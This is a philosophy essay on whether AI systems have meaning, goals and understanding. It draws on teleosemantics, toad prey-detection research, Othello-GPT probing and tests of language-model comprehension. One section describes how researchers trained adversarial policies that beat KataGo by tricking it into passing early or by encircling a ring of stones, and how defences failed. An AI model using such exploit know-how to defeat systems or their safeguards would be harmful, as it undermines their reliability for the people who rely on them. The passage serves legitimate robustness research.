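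A critic might object that Millikan's theory gives the frog's state too much meaning. The frog needed oxygen and gravity as well as food, but nobody thinks its state represents those. Millikan can reply that a state's meaning includes only conditions that vary along with it, and gravity doesn't vary. Infected flies are a harder case for her. An infected fly could kill the frog, and so could a crow standing nearby, so the snaps that helped frogs to multiply were presumably at uninfected flies with no crow nearby. It seems odd to say that a frog's visual state represents all of that.

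Paul Pietroski objects that Millikan's theory can also give the wrong explanation of what an animal does. He imagines creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise. This happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", because the absence of snorf made climbing the hill useful. But if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will run towards it. Millikan accepts that the state is about snorf. She argues that a state can represent something other than what triggers it, since otherwise a tortoise could never think of something as food, because nutrition is invisible.

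Neander would say that the kimu's state means red, because she derives a state's meaning from the system that produces it. On her theory, a sensory state means C if the system has the function of producing it in response to C, with the response triggered by the features that make something C. No frog has ever responded to nutritional value by sight, so natural selection can't have favoured frogs for doing so. It favoured a response to things that look a certain way, because in the frog's surroundings those things were often food. For Neander, then, the frog's state means that something small, dark and moving is there. When the frog snaps at a dark speck of dirt, its visual system has made no mistake, even though the frog gets no food.

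Neander's theory still allows for errors. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and its visual state is false. She also has an answer to Dretske's problem about the bacteria, which arises whenever an animal senses one thing by means of another. When both a cow and the light it reflects qualify as what we see, her rule picks the cow, because we respond to the cow by responding to the light and not the other way around.

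### The toad experiments

Neander based her case on studies of toads, which biologists understand far better than the frogs in philosophers' examples. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarises decades of this work, which began in the early 1960s. His team moved black shapes around a common toad at a constant speed, against a white background, and counted how often the toad turned towards them.

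The toad turned and snapped at a strip moving lengthwise, as a worm crawls, but not at the same strip moving at right angles to its length, which the researchers nicknamed the "anti-worm". The toad responded to the strip's orientation relative to its movement, so a horizontal strip was a "worm" when it moved horizontally and an "anti-worm" when it moved up or down. Young toads made this distinction as soon as they had changed from tadpoles, which eat plants, without any experience of catching prey. This suggests that evolution gave them the ability, though learning can modify it. After an experimenter repeatedly offers a toad mealworms by hand, the toad starts treating large moving things, including the hand, as prey.

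Ewert found matching responses in a type of cell called T5.2, in a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes. His team recorded from these cells while toads moved about freely:

- When a worm-like strip appeared at the side of a toad's view, the cell's firing rate rose sharply. Just after the peak, the toad began to turn towards the strip.
- When the strip was close in front, the rate shot up, the toad snapped, and the cell fell silent during the snap.
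- When the strip moved as an anti-worm, the cell fired only once or twice and the toad stayed still.
- When a toad was inattentive, even the worm-like strip produced only weak firing, and the toad made no attempt to catch it.

The researchers also destroyed an area of the brain that normally inhibits the T5.2 cells. The cells then fired in very strong bursts, and both the cells and the toads stopped distinguishing worms from anti-worms. When the team electrically stimulated the layer of the brain where these cells lie, toads went through the motions of catching prey as if they had seen some. So the cells respond to a particular kind of shape, and their activity helps cause the snap.

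If we adjust Neander's "small, dark, moving thing" to include the shape that toads prefer, the two theories give these verdicts on the toad's state:

| What sets off the state | Millikan ("food") | Neander ("small, dark, moving thing") |
|---|---|---|
| A live worm | true | true |
| A cardboard strip moving lengthwise | false | true |
| An electrode, with nothing in view | false | false |
| Something edible but the wrong shape, in a toad with the brain damage | true | false |

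Millikan and Neander could agree on every fact about the toad, including when it will snap. They disagree about which snaps involve a mistake, and the experiments alone can't show who is right. Ewert's preference for the term "prey detectors" over "worm detectors" doesn't settle the dispute in Millikan's favour, because by "prey" he means a category of shapes that he defined by how toads behave, which covers beetles, woodlice and millipedes as well as worms.

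Neander argues that scientists describe visual states to explain how an animal sees. *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* (Mendelovici and Bourget, 2019), a review of her 2017 book, reports two principles behind this argument. A visual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and the brain must extract the state's content from what reaches the retina. The content "food" satisfies neither principle. This seems convincing for vision science, but it leaves room for Millikan's answer when the question is what the toad gains from having the state.

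Martinez, in *A Mark of the Mental*, another review of the book, doubts that causes are as clear-cut as Neander needs. Scientists who studied cells in the frog's retina in the 1950s said they were describing a system for detecting a bug within reach, and it isn't obviously wrong to say that toads, too, respond to bugs by responding to how bugs look. He also points out that a system can respond to something without representing it. A gland releases melatonin when the light fades, and this makes the animal sleepy. The gland has the function of responding to darkness, but the melatonin's function may be only to cause sleep, not to carry information about the time of day.

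Neander applied her theory only to perception, leaving out beliefs and desires. Mendelovici and Bourget suspect that it is even narrower. They argue that it suits the unconscious states scientists find in toad brains, but that she hasn't shown it explains familiar cases like tasting coffee. Her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the most serious objection to all teleological theories is that nobody has made clear how they explain thoughts about democracy, quarks or tomorrow. Thoughts about tomorrow, for example, are not caused by tomorrow. This is an important limit on applying the theories to language models, which have learned about all these subjects from text and produce sentences about them.

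### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how someone could learn Chinese using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Looking up a word leads only to other words, so the learner never reaches anything outside the dictionary. Harnad thought that computer programs which manipulate symbols had the same difficulty, and called it the symbol grounding problem. Language models turn each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called a vector, and calculate with those. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how such vectors can be about things in the world, unless people interpret them that way. They call this modern version of Harnad's question the vector grounding problem.

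Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts it and answers their messages itself. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so it seems its signals about coconuts can't mean anything to it. Bender and Koller predicted that it would be found out when a castaway asked for something new, such as instructions for building a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions well, so the sceptic has to argue that even perfect replies could lack meaning.

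Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding pictures doesn't settle what a system's internal states are about, because linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog leaves open what makes the system's representation of the image about dogs. The same goes for linking a word to other words, to a database or to what another speaker means by it. Their example is CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Its training rewarded only correct matches, so they doubt that its states have the function of tracking dogs. Goldstein and Levinstein give images more weight because they think visual input weakens the objection that a system has no contact with the world. But if meaning depends on function, a camera helps only if training also makes the system's success depend on what is in front of the camera.

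According to the theories that Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on, an internal state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing through a causal link and has a history that gives it the function of carrying that information.

The octopus story is meant to show that there is no causal link. But the link can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they have heard or read the words of others who have dealt with it. Text about uranium connects a language model to uranium in a similar way. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the thing represented needn't be a cause at all. A barometer reading represents a coming storm because falling air pressure produces both the reading and the storm. These replies seem good enough to answer the complaint that a text-only system has no connection with the world. (They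 also apply to the octopus, since coconuts helped to cause the castaways' messages.)

The condition about function is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière first look for suitable functions in preference tuning. They imagine judges who rank pairs of responses purely by accuracy. When developers tune a model on these rankings, internal states that carry information about Paris, for instance, will last if they help the model say true things about Paris. On this view, the states then have the function of tracking facts about the city, and when the model invents a street there, it has made a mistake about Paris. A model can therefore represent things in the world even if it often gets them wrong.

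They also argue, more controversially, that pretraining can be enough in some areas. People can describe any situation in a huge number of ways. A network that memorised every description would need far more capacity than one that kept track of the situation and worked out what someone would write about it. Training a network to predict text therefore favours tracking the situation behind the text. Researchers can check whether networks really do this.

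### Evidence from inside networks

The best-known check used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or description of the board. It learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a smaller network, called a probe, to predict from Othello-GPT's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probe was wrong 1.7% of the time.

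An accurate probe doesn't prove that the network uses this information, since the probe might have learned the rules itself and worked out the position from a record of the moves. To test this, Neel Nanda and colleagues edited the network's activity to flip a piece from the opponent's side to the player's, and Othello-GPT's predictions changed to fit the altered position. Like Ewert with his electrode, they produced an internal state without its usual cause and got the behaviour that normally goes with it. The network also played just as well in games that began with an opening move missing from its training data, which is hard to explain by memorisation.

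Goldstein and Levinstein use such results to argue that language models meet five conditions philosophers have placed on representation: an internal state must carry information about the world, affect what the model does, take part in sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and have arisen through some process of selection. As evidence of mirrored structure, they cite an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples that matched names of reddish colours with numerical colour codes. GPT-3 could then work out codes for blues, so it must have learned from text how the colours are related. Other researchers were able to read the locations of places and the dates of events from activity inside Llama-2, another model that had learned only from text.

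These findings make it hard to deny that the states carry information and affect what the models write. The sceptics' best remaining objection is that the states don't meet the condition about selection. Goldstein and Levinstein interpret the slogan "stochastic parrots", which says that language models only string words together by probability, as a claim about function. On this interpretation, training selects the models for predicting words, so none of their states has the function of representing the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means to predicting words. For example, representing some physics helps a model predict the next line of a physics textbook.

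The reply is right, because a means can have a function of its own. A frog's prey-catching system exists because it helped frogs to reproduce, but it still has the function of catching prey. But Othello is an unusually favourable example. The list of moves fixes the whole position, and Goldstein and Levinstein themselves compare the rules to a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. A network can't reliably predict legal Othello moves if it describes the position wrongly, but it can predict ordinary text while describing the world wrongly, as it would if it answered "Warsaw" after Poland had moved its capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this limit and claim only that pretraining can give states content about the world in certain areas.

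### The world, the text or what people believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper, argues that a pretrained model's states represent word statistics, and that tuning makes them represent human beliefs. The paper thus accepts that the states have content. The dispute is about what the relevant function is directed at, much like the dispute over whether a frog represents food or a small dark thing.

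Millikan's and Neander's theories both give this view some support in the case of pretraining. Millikan asks what had to be the case for a state to help the model succeed, and during pretraining the model succeeded when the text continued as predicted, whether or not the text was true. Neander asks what the states respond to, and only text reaches the model. Her preference for distant causes could still make the states about the world, if a model responds to the world by responding to text, just as we respond to cows by responding to light. But that requires training to have favoured the model for responding to the world, which is the point in dispute. Training may have done so where the text closely follows the facts, as in Othello, but probably did not where people often write falsehoods.

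The claim about tuning is also plausible for models that learn from human judges, since training stabilises the judges' mistakes along with their knowledge. If most judges believe that people use only 10% of their brains, training will favour states that track this belief over states that track the facts. On topics where the judges are right, the two kinds of state work equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this difficulty in their example by supposing the judges rank responses by how true they *are*. Real judges can only go by what they think is true, though they can look things up.

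But beliefs are also part of the world. A state that tracks what people believe about brains is about people, and it is wrong if they believe something else. So even if the paper is correct, tuning gives a model states that are about more than relations between words.

The argument is weaker for models that learn from tasks a computer can check. When a coding agent's reward depends on whether its program passes a set of tests, nobody's opinion of the program affects the score. If a state helps the agent predict whether a function will crash, training preserves that state because it is right about the function. People wrote the tests, and their mistaken beliefs can affect what the tests check, but whether the program crashes doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. This kind of training is perhaps the clearest case for saying that some of a model's states are about things outside language, even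 if those things are mostly other programs.

### The meaning of the words a model produces

Jumbly Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that either pretraining or later tuning gives a model's internal states content about the world. Suppose developers trained a network on a sophisticated artificial language whose words had never referred to anything. The network would presumably still learn to predict the next word very well, so success at prediction can't be enough for meaning. Grindrod also thinks it would be odd if tuning gave the states meaning, since it is a minor procedure and pretrained models were impressive without it.

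His first point is correct, but it doesn't count against the claim that pretraining can produce content when the world shaped the text, because the text in his imaginary language doesn't reflect anything a system could track. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer the second point by separating how impressive a system is from whether its states mean anything. This seems right, since a frog's visual state can be true or false even though frogs aren't very impressive. A small change in training can greatly affect content if it changes what counts as success.

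Grindrod proposes asking about the words a model produces instead of its internal states. On Millikan's theory, words have functions because people keep reproducing them for what they do. Speakers and hearers both benefit when a statement gives the hearer a true belief, so people go on making statements, and the function of a statement is to produce such a belief. A particular statement has this function because of its history, whatever is going on in the speaker's head. An ant that happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand hasn't made a statement, because the history of those words plays no part in why the marks are there. But that history helps explain why a language model writes the same words, since the model learned from an enormous record of people using words for particular purposes.

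This makes it fairly easy, perhaps too easy, for a model's output to be meaningful. Grindrod wants to exclude a very simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one, because it wouldn't capture *why* people use the words they do. But that program's words also come from human writing, and it is hard to say how much of the words' use a program must capture before their functions help explain its output. He grants that this needs more work.

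He also applies a theory by the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished people who know a thing at first hand from those who only use its name. Aristotle's friends could add to what the name "Aristotle" conveyed by meeting him. We can only use the information they passed on, but we still succeed in talking about him. On this view, a language model talks about everything the way we talk about Aristotle, relying on information that others passed on.

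Grindrod cites the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who made the related point in 2021 that inspecting an AI system's inner workings may not settle whether it means anything. Many philosophers think meaning depends partly on a system's surroundings. If so, two systems with the same inner workings could differ in what they mean. This concern differs from that of the sceptics about pretraining, who question whether training has given the internal states the right function.

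The meaning of a model's words is a poor guide to what its internal states are about, and vice versa. If a chatbot writes "I will delete the backups", the sentence states an intention in English whatever the network is doing, so it doesn't show that any state inside the network is about backups. An agent that has learned to manage a server might have a state about backups and delete them without mentioning them.

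## Can goal pursuit come apart from understanding?

An agent that deletes backups needs some way of telling when there are backups to delete. This suggests that a system can't pursue goals unless some of its states have semantic content, so the sceptics would be right that goals require understanding in that sense. But that sense is undemanding, since even a frog has states with semantic content. When sceptics such as Brooks deny that a machine understands anything, they usually mean that it lacks comprehension, and goal pursuit seems to need much less of that.

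### Why goals bring content with them

In Dretske's example of the bird that learns to eat red pellets, Butlin explains, the bird's visual state represents red pellets once the bird uses it as an indicator of them, and Dretske is willing to say that the bird believes they are there. The state's correlation with red pellets gives it its content and also led the bird to learn to peck in response to it, so the bird pecks because of what the state means.

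The argument applies to any system that has goals in Butlin's sense:

1. The system has learned to give different outputs in different situations.
2. It can do this only if some internal state differs between those situations.
3. Learning preserved the link between the state and the output because the state tracks the situation.
4. On a teleosemantic theory, a state that learning preserved for tracking something has the function of tracking it. The state is therefore about that thing and can be wrong about it.

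If a system could pursue goals without having content, one of these steps would have to fail. Suppose a robot with no sensors learns by trial and error to get out of a maze by turning left, left and then right. Nothing in the robot tracks the walls, but it has to count its turns, and if it counts one too many, it will turn right too early. So even this robot has a state that can be wrong, though only about its own place in the sequence.

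Step 4 is the easiest to doubt. Just as Martinez suggested that melatonin may cause sleep without carrying information about the time of day, someone could say that a simple learner's states trigger the right movements without representing anything. Whether goals always bring content therefore depends on how strict a theory of content is. Under a stricter theory, some systems would learn to act for results without having any content at all. That would separate goals from understanding even further, so it wouldn't help the sceptics.

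### Describing and directing at once

A simple agent may need very little representational content. We usually explain what people do by citing a belief about how things are and a desire about how they should be. Millikan argued in 1995 that the most basic representations both describe how things are and direct what to do. She called them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end.

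One of her examples is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call signals to her chicks where the food is and directs them to come. It brings them running directly, so they don't have to combine a belief about the food with a desire to eat. The call can fail because there is no food or because the chicks don't come.

Millikan thinks such a representation is simpler than a belief and a desire joined together. An animal with separate beliefs and desires needs extra machinery to combine them, because neither a pure description nor a pure goal is useful to it until something connects the facts with what it needs. The firing of the toad cells just before a snap means roughly "prey there, snap there", and it probably doesn't involve any such machinery.

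The Q-learning system described earlier isn't much more sophisticated. Its estimate for action *a2* settles at 9, because *a2* leads to a reward of 10 one step later and the discount factor is 0.9. An immediate reward of 9 would have produced the same estimate, and so would a reward of about 11.1 two steps later, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 11.1 is about 9. The number doesn't record which of these happened. It rates the action, and because the system picks the action with the highest rating, the rating also directs what the system does.

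R-Max plans with a model it has learned, and it stores where its actions lead in one table and rewards in another. This is a small step towards having separate beliefs and desires.

### Acting for an outcome that nothing represents

A system can also act for the sake of an outcome without representing that outcome. Monte Carlo control does this to some extent. It takes *a2* because of the outcome *a2* leads to, but it stores only the average reward that followed *a2*, not the outcome itself.

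Some reinforcement learners store even less. A policy-gradient method makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely without giving the network an estimate of their value. DeepSeek trained R1 in roughly this way. The scores were part of the training program, which users of the finished model never run. The finished network has to produce the right steps in the right situations, but nothing in it has to represent the reward or the result that earned it.

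A large network may represent the outcome it pursues, because doing so could help it choose good steps. But a researcher who finds no representation of a goal inside a system can't conclude that the system has no goal. The researcher should expect to find states that represent the present situation, such as where the ball is on the screen or which test has just failed.

### Six cases compared

The table sets out how goals, content and comprehension come apart.

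| Case | Goal | Semantic content | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | no, only a function | none | none |
| Thermostat | for Wright yes, for Butlin no | thin: "too cold, turn on the heat" | none |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | for Wright yes, for Butlin no | thin: "more sugar this way, keep going" | none |
| Model-free learner, such as DQN | yes | about the present screen and the value of each move | almost none |
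| Model-based planner, such as R-Max | yes | separate contents about what leads to what and about reward | slight |
| Language-model agent trained on long tasks | yes | rich, though philosophers dispute how much of it concerns the world | considerable but uneven |

The thermostat has content because an engineer gave its metal strip the job of gauging temperature, and the bacterium has content because of natural selection. The bacterium swims straight while the sugar around it is increasing, and turns in a random direction more often when the sugar is decreasing. Butlin denies that either has goals, because neither has learned anything.

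DQN learned to play many Atari games, but it had to learn each one separately. Butlin notes that training it on a new game made it lose the ability to play the old one. A person who learns in one game that a ball bounces off a paddle can use this in the next, but DQN could not. R-Max does a little better, because it can work out the consequences of sequences of actions it hasn't yet tried. But its tables need a row for every action in every state, so it works only in finite environments and can do nothing with a state it has never encountered.

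The last row is the most controversial. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations. In 2024 they thought it was unclear whether a language model's outputs were stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They found the models' play in games suggestive but not decisive. Agents that keep working on a program until its tests pass strengthen the case for goals, at least in that kind of work.

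On either Wright's or Butlin's account, then, goals appear in the table well before much comprehension does.

### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett called this pattern "competence without comprehension". A newly hatched cuckoo, still blind, pushes the other eggs out of the nest. Its foster parents will then bring all their food to the cuckoo, which is a good reason to push the eggs out, but the chick doesn't need to know it. The reason isn't in the chick's head, but it explains the behaviour because natural selection favoured chicks that behaved this way.

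Dennett saw the same idea in Alan Turing's work on computing. "Computers" were originally people who did sums for a living and knew what arithmetic was. Turing showed that a machine could do their work by following simple steps, without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett still thought comprehension was real, but that it came in degrees and was built out of many competences, none of which involves much comprehension on its own.

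An obvious objection is that these skills are narrow. A cuckoo chick will push almost anything of about the right size out of the nest, including objects that experimenters put there. An agent that copes with situations nobody prepared it for seems to need more than a collection of tricks. Many philosophers who study understanding would agree. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), these philosophers tend to describe understanding as grasping how things are connected, which allows someone to deal with new circumstances and work out what would happen if things were different.

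In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) proposes a "Functioning Criterion", which says that a system has semantic understanding only if the relationships between the meanings of its states explain how it works and what it does. If a system writes a poem, for example, the meanings of the words must help to explain why it chose them. She leaves open whether understanding also requires consciousness.

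Titus argues that ChatGPT probably fails the test. Its developers trained it mainly to predict which words occur where. Since people place words according to their meaning, a system could produce sensible text by tracking only placement. She thinks this explains ChatGPT's output better than sensitivity to meaning does, and that its later tuning doesn't change that.

Her criterion supports separating goals from understanding in the simpler cases, because a toad and DQN can both act for a result without meeting it. The state that makes a toad snap influences its behaviour because of what the state tracks, but it is related in meaning to few of the toad's other states. The same is true of DQN.

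The objection about open-ended skill may still be correct. Perhaps no system could cope with a wide range of new situations without understanding a good deal. But then any machine that does cope with them understands a good deal, and the sceptics are wrong to deny it. Anyone who uses this objection to argue that AI systems will never understand anything must also predict that they will never have this skill.

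### How attackers beat superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of how far skill can exceed understanding. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Reinforcement learning has produced programs that play far better than any human. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo played the famous "Move 37", which went against centuries of accepted wisdom, so the programs weren't merely copying people.

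In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it searches ahead before choosing. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it considers for each move.

The team trained an attacker program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. Its first successful strategy was to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker.

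The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring itself. KataGo fails to defend the ring, and the attacker captures all of it. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs, but it beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Human experts learned this strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

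Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start some of the program's practice games from positions with rings. The second was to run nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. The third was to build a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. They trained a fresh attacker against each resulting program. The table combines their figures with those of Wang and colleagues and one from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the later experiments.

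| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, with no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after practising with rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

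After a round of training against an attack, KataGo usually beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time, but it would fail again when the ring was slightly different. Human players find all these rings about equally easy to handle, and anyone can explain the danger to a beginner in a few sentences.

KataGo's developer suggested that the network evaluates whether a group is safe by a local method that doesn't extend to large rings. This would explain why training on one ring helps so little with the next. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the type of network probably isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the self-play training, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

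KataGo meets Butlin's criterion for having the goal of winning, and it also has states about the board. It beats professionals even though it doesn't seem to understand a simple fact about what makes a group safe. It therefore seems to be a clear case of a system that pursues a goal extremely well despite a serious gap in its understanding.

The results also partly support the objection about open-ended skill. KataGo's skill fails exactly where its grasp of the game fails, and more search only partly makes up for this. If a program can have such gaps in a game with simple rules, we should expect more of them in ordinary life. But the gaps are easy to miss, because playing well against KataGo doesn't reveal them, and only an opponent trained for the purpose found this one. A gap also doesn't prove that a system comprehends nothing, since people keep falling for optical illusions they know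 about.

### Testing comprehension in language models

When a person can define a haiku correctly, we assume they could also recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this holds for language models. The paper calls a small set of questions a "keystone" if no human could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" when it passes the keystone but gets the concept wrong elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake fronts built to look like real settlements.

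In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when the researchers asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. A person might misunderstand the scheme or be bad at finding rhymes, but it would be strange for a person to give this combination of answers.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time on each of two tasks, producing an example that met given conditions and editing an example as requested. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of examples, compared with the half they would have got wrong by guessing.

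They also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, asked them whether the example was correct. A score of 0 means that a model's answers were always consistent, and 1 means that they were no more consistent than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.04. But R1 was no better than the other models at applying the concepts, so a model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong.

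These are failures of comprehension, because the models couldn't use what they could state. It is less certain how much they differ from human failures. The researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they didn't test people on the same tasks. Some tasks, such as spotting psychological biases in internet forum posts, might be hard even for people who can define the biases.

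The models in the study are also well out of date. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested models on stories in which they have to work out what a character believes. Small changes to such stories used to make GPT-3 answer wrongly. Newer models handled the changes much better, and a version of Claude that reasons before answering did better than the same model without reasoning, though two of the altered stories remained difficult.

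More reasoning doesn't always help, however. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Models often formed a wrong belief about a puzzle early on. They later questioned it at least once in 89.4% of attempts, but gave it up in only 7.5%. In 36 attempts, a model worked out the correct solution and then rejected it, usually after inventing something that wasn't in the picture. A system that fully understood its own reasoning would presumably not do this, though people also defend mistaken first impressions.

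Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to make sense of such mixed results. They look at the mechanisms inside a model and distinguish three levels of understanding:

- Conceptual understanding: the model has a single internal feature that connects many different descriptions of the same thing.
- State-of-the-world understanding: the model links such features into facts, and keeps track of them when they change.
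- Principled understanding: the model has found a compact rule that connects many facts, so it no longer has to memorise them one by one.

Their main example of the first level is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input names the bridge, describes it in another language or shows a picture of it. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude brought every conversation round to the bridge, and said it *was* the bridge when asked about its physical form. The network described earlier, which learned to add numbers on a circle, is an example of the third level.

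The bridge experiment probably provides the kind of evidence Titus asked for. The placement of words alone can't easily explain why one feature responds to English phrases, foreign phrases and photographs, and changing the feature changed what Claude wrote in a way that fits what the feature is about. But the experiment concerns single features, and her criterion also requires the right relationships between them.

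Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that models understand everything they write about. The same model also contains memorised text and crude shortcuts, and different mechanisms may handle different tasks. This could explain potemkins. A model might define a rhyme scheme by recalling a definition from its training data, but write a poem using mechanisms that have little to do with that definition. If so, whether a model understands depends on the task.

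Some critics think none of this amounts to understanding. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models learn only "shadows" of meaningful language, since people can check the sentence "snow is white" against actual snow, but a model has only text to work with. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that even a very detailed model of the world gets its significance only from the people who interpret and use it, because it isn't part of a shared practice.

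The first criticism fits a model that has only read text. It fits a coding agent much less well, because the agent can write that a function returns a sorted list, run the function and find out that it doesn't. Nothing a system does would count against the second criticism. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) takes the opposite view that a system understands a concept if its internal states play the role that the concept plays in people. This dispute is about what deserves the name "understanding" and doesn't lead to different predictions about what the system will achieve.

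### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The dispute may matter little to performance, as an example from mathematics shows. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians used several different checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

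Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". If understanding a proof means being able to say briefly why it works, nobody had shown that they understood this one when the checkers accepted it.

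Proof-checking programs are a good example of competence without comprehension. Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the assumptions and what has already been proved (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). It does this far more reliably than any mathematician, but nobody thinks it understands what a prime number is.

Claude's case is harder to judge. One could argue that finding such a proof takes real comprehension of mathematics, so Claude must have it. But if Claude comprehends nothing, then comprehension isn't needed to help solve a problem that defeated mathematicians for 167 years. Either way, whatever sceptics say AI lacks hasn't kept it from reaching the highest level of achievement in mathematics.

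Alpöge worked on the proof too, so his comprehension may have supplied some of what Claude lacked. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because a checker can reject a bad step at once, so a system can make many mistakes on the way to a proof without harming the result. In a negotiation or a laboratory, a mistake may reveal what the system is trying to do or use up materials that it can't replace, so a gap in comprehension is likely to hinder it more than in mathematics.

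## Would an exact copy with no history be any less dangerous?

Wright, Millikan and Butlin all define functions or goals by a system's past, but what a system will do next depends on its present state. Systems in the same state normally have similar pasts, but in a famous philosophical example, an exact copy has the same state as the original without its history.

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact replica of him. This Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and goes on writing his articles. Davidson thought that Swampman would mean nothing by his words, because he had never learned them. Teleosemantics implies the same conclusion for a different reason. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains that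 Swampman has no parents, so he belongs to no lineage that natural selection could have shaped.

Millikan imagines that an exact double of you forms by cosmic accident and is suddenly sitting beside you. Its heart pumps, but pumping isn't its heart's function. Its eyes don't have the function of helping it find its way, and scratching an itch has no function for it either.

Many people find this absurd. Millikan replies by comparing the double's heart to fool's gold. People who knew what "gold" meant have still mistaken fool's gold for it, and their mistake doesn't show that gold is whatever looks like gold. She adds that in our world a thing's present abilities are "an infallible index" of its having proper functions, since nothing nearly as complex as a human body has ever come together without the right kind of history. But these abilities are evidence of proper functions and don't constitute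 them. If an accidental double turned up, she would conclude only that this evidence can mislead.

This is a good defence of her definition, but the comparison is weak in one respect. Fool's gold is brittle and gives off sulphur fumes when heated, so a chemist has good reason to distinguish it from gold. Your heart and your double's heart would give the same result in every test, and a surgeon would treat them the same way.

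### Mimics, copies and merged models

Swampman is unlikely ever to exist, but developers can make something rather like him. Butlin points out that an agent's behaviour in a given environment amounts to a list of what it does in each state. In the Q-learning example, the trained system takes *a2* in state *s1* and *a4* in state *s2*. A developer can use these pairs to train a second network by supervised learning, with the states as inputs and the actions as the correct outputs. The second network will do what the first one does, but it has never received a reward, and it would have learned *a3* just as readily if that had been the listed action.

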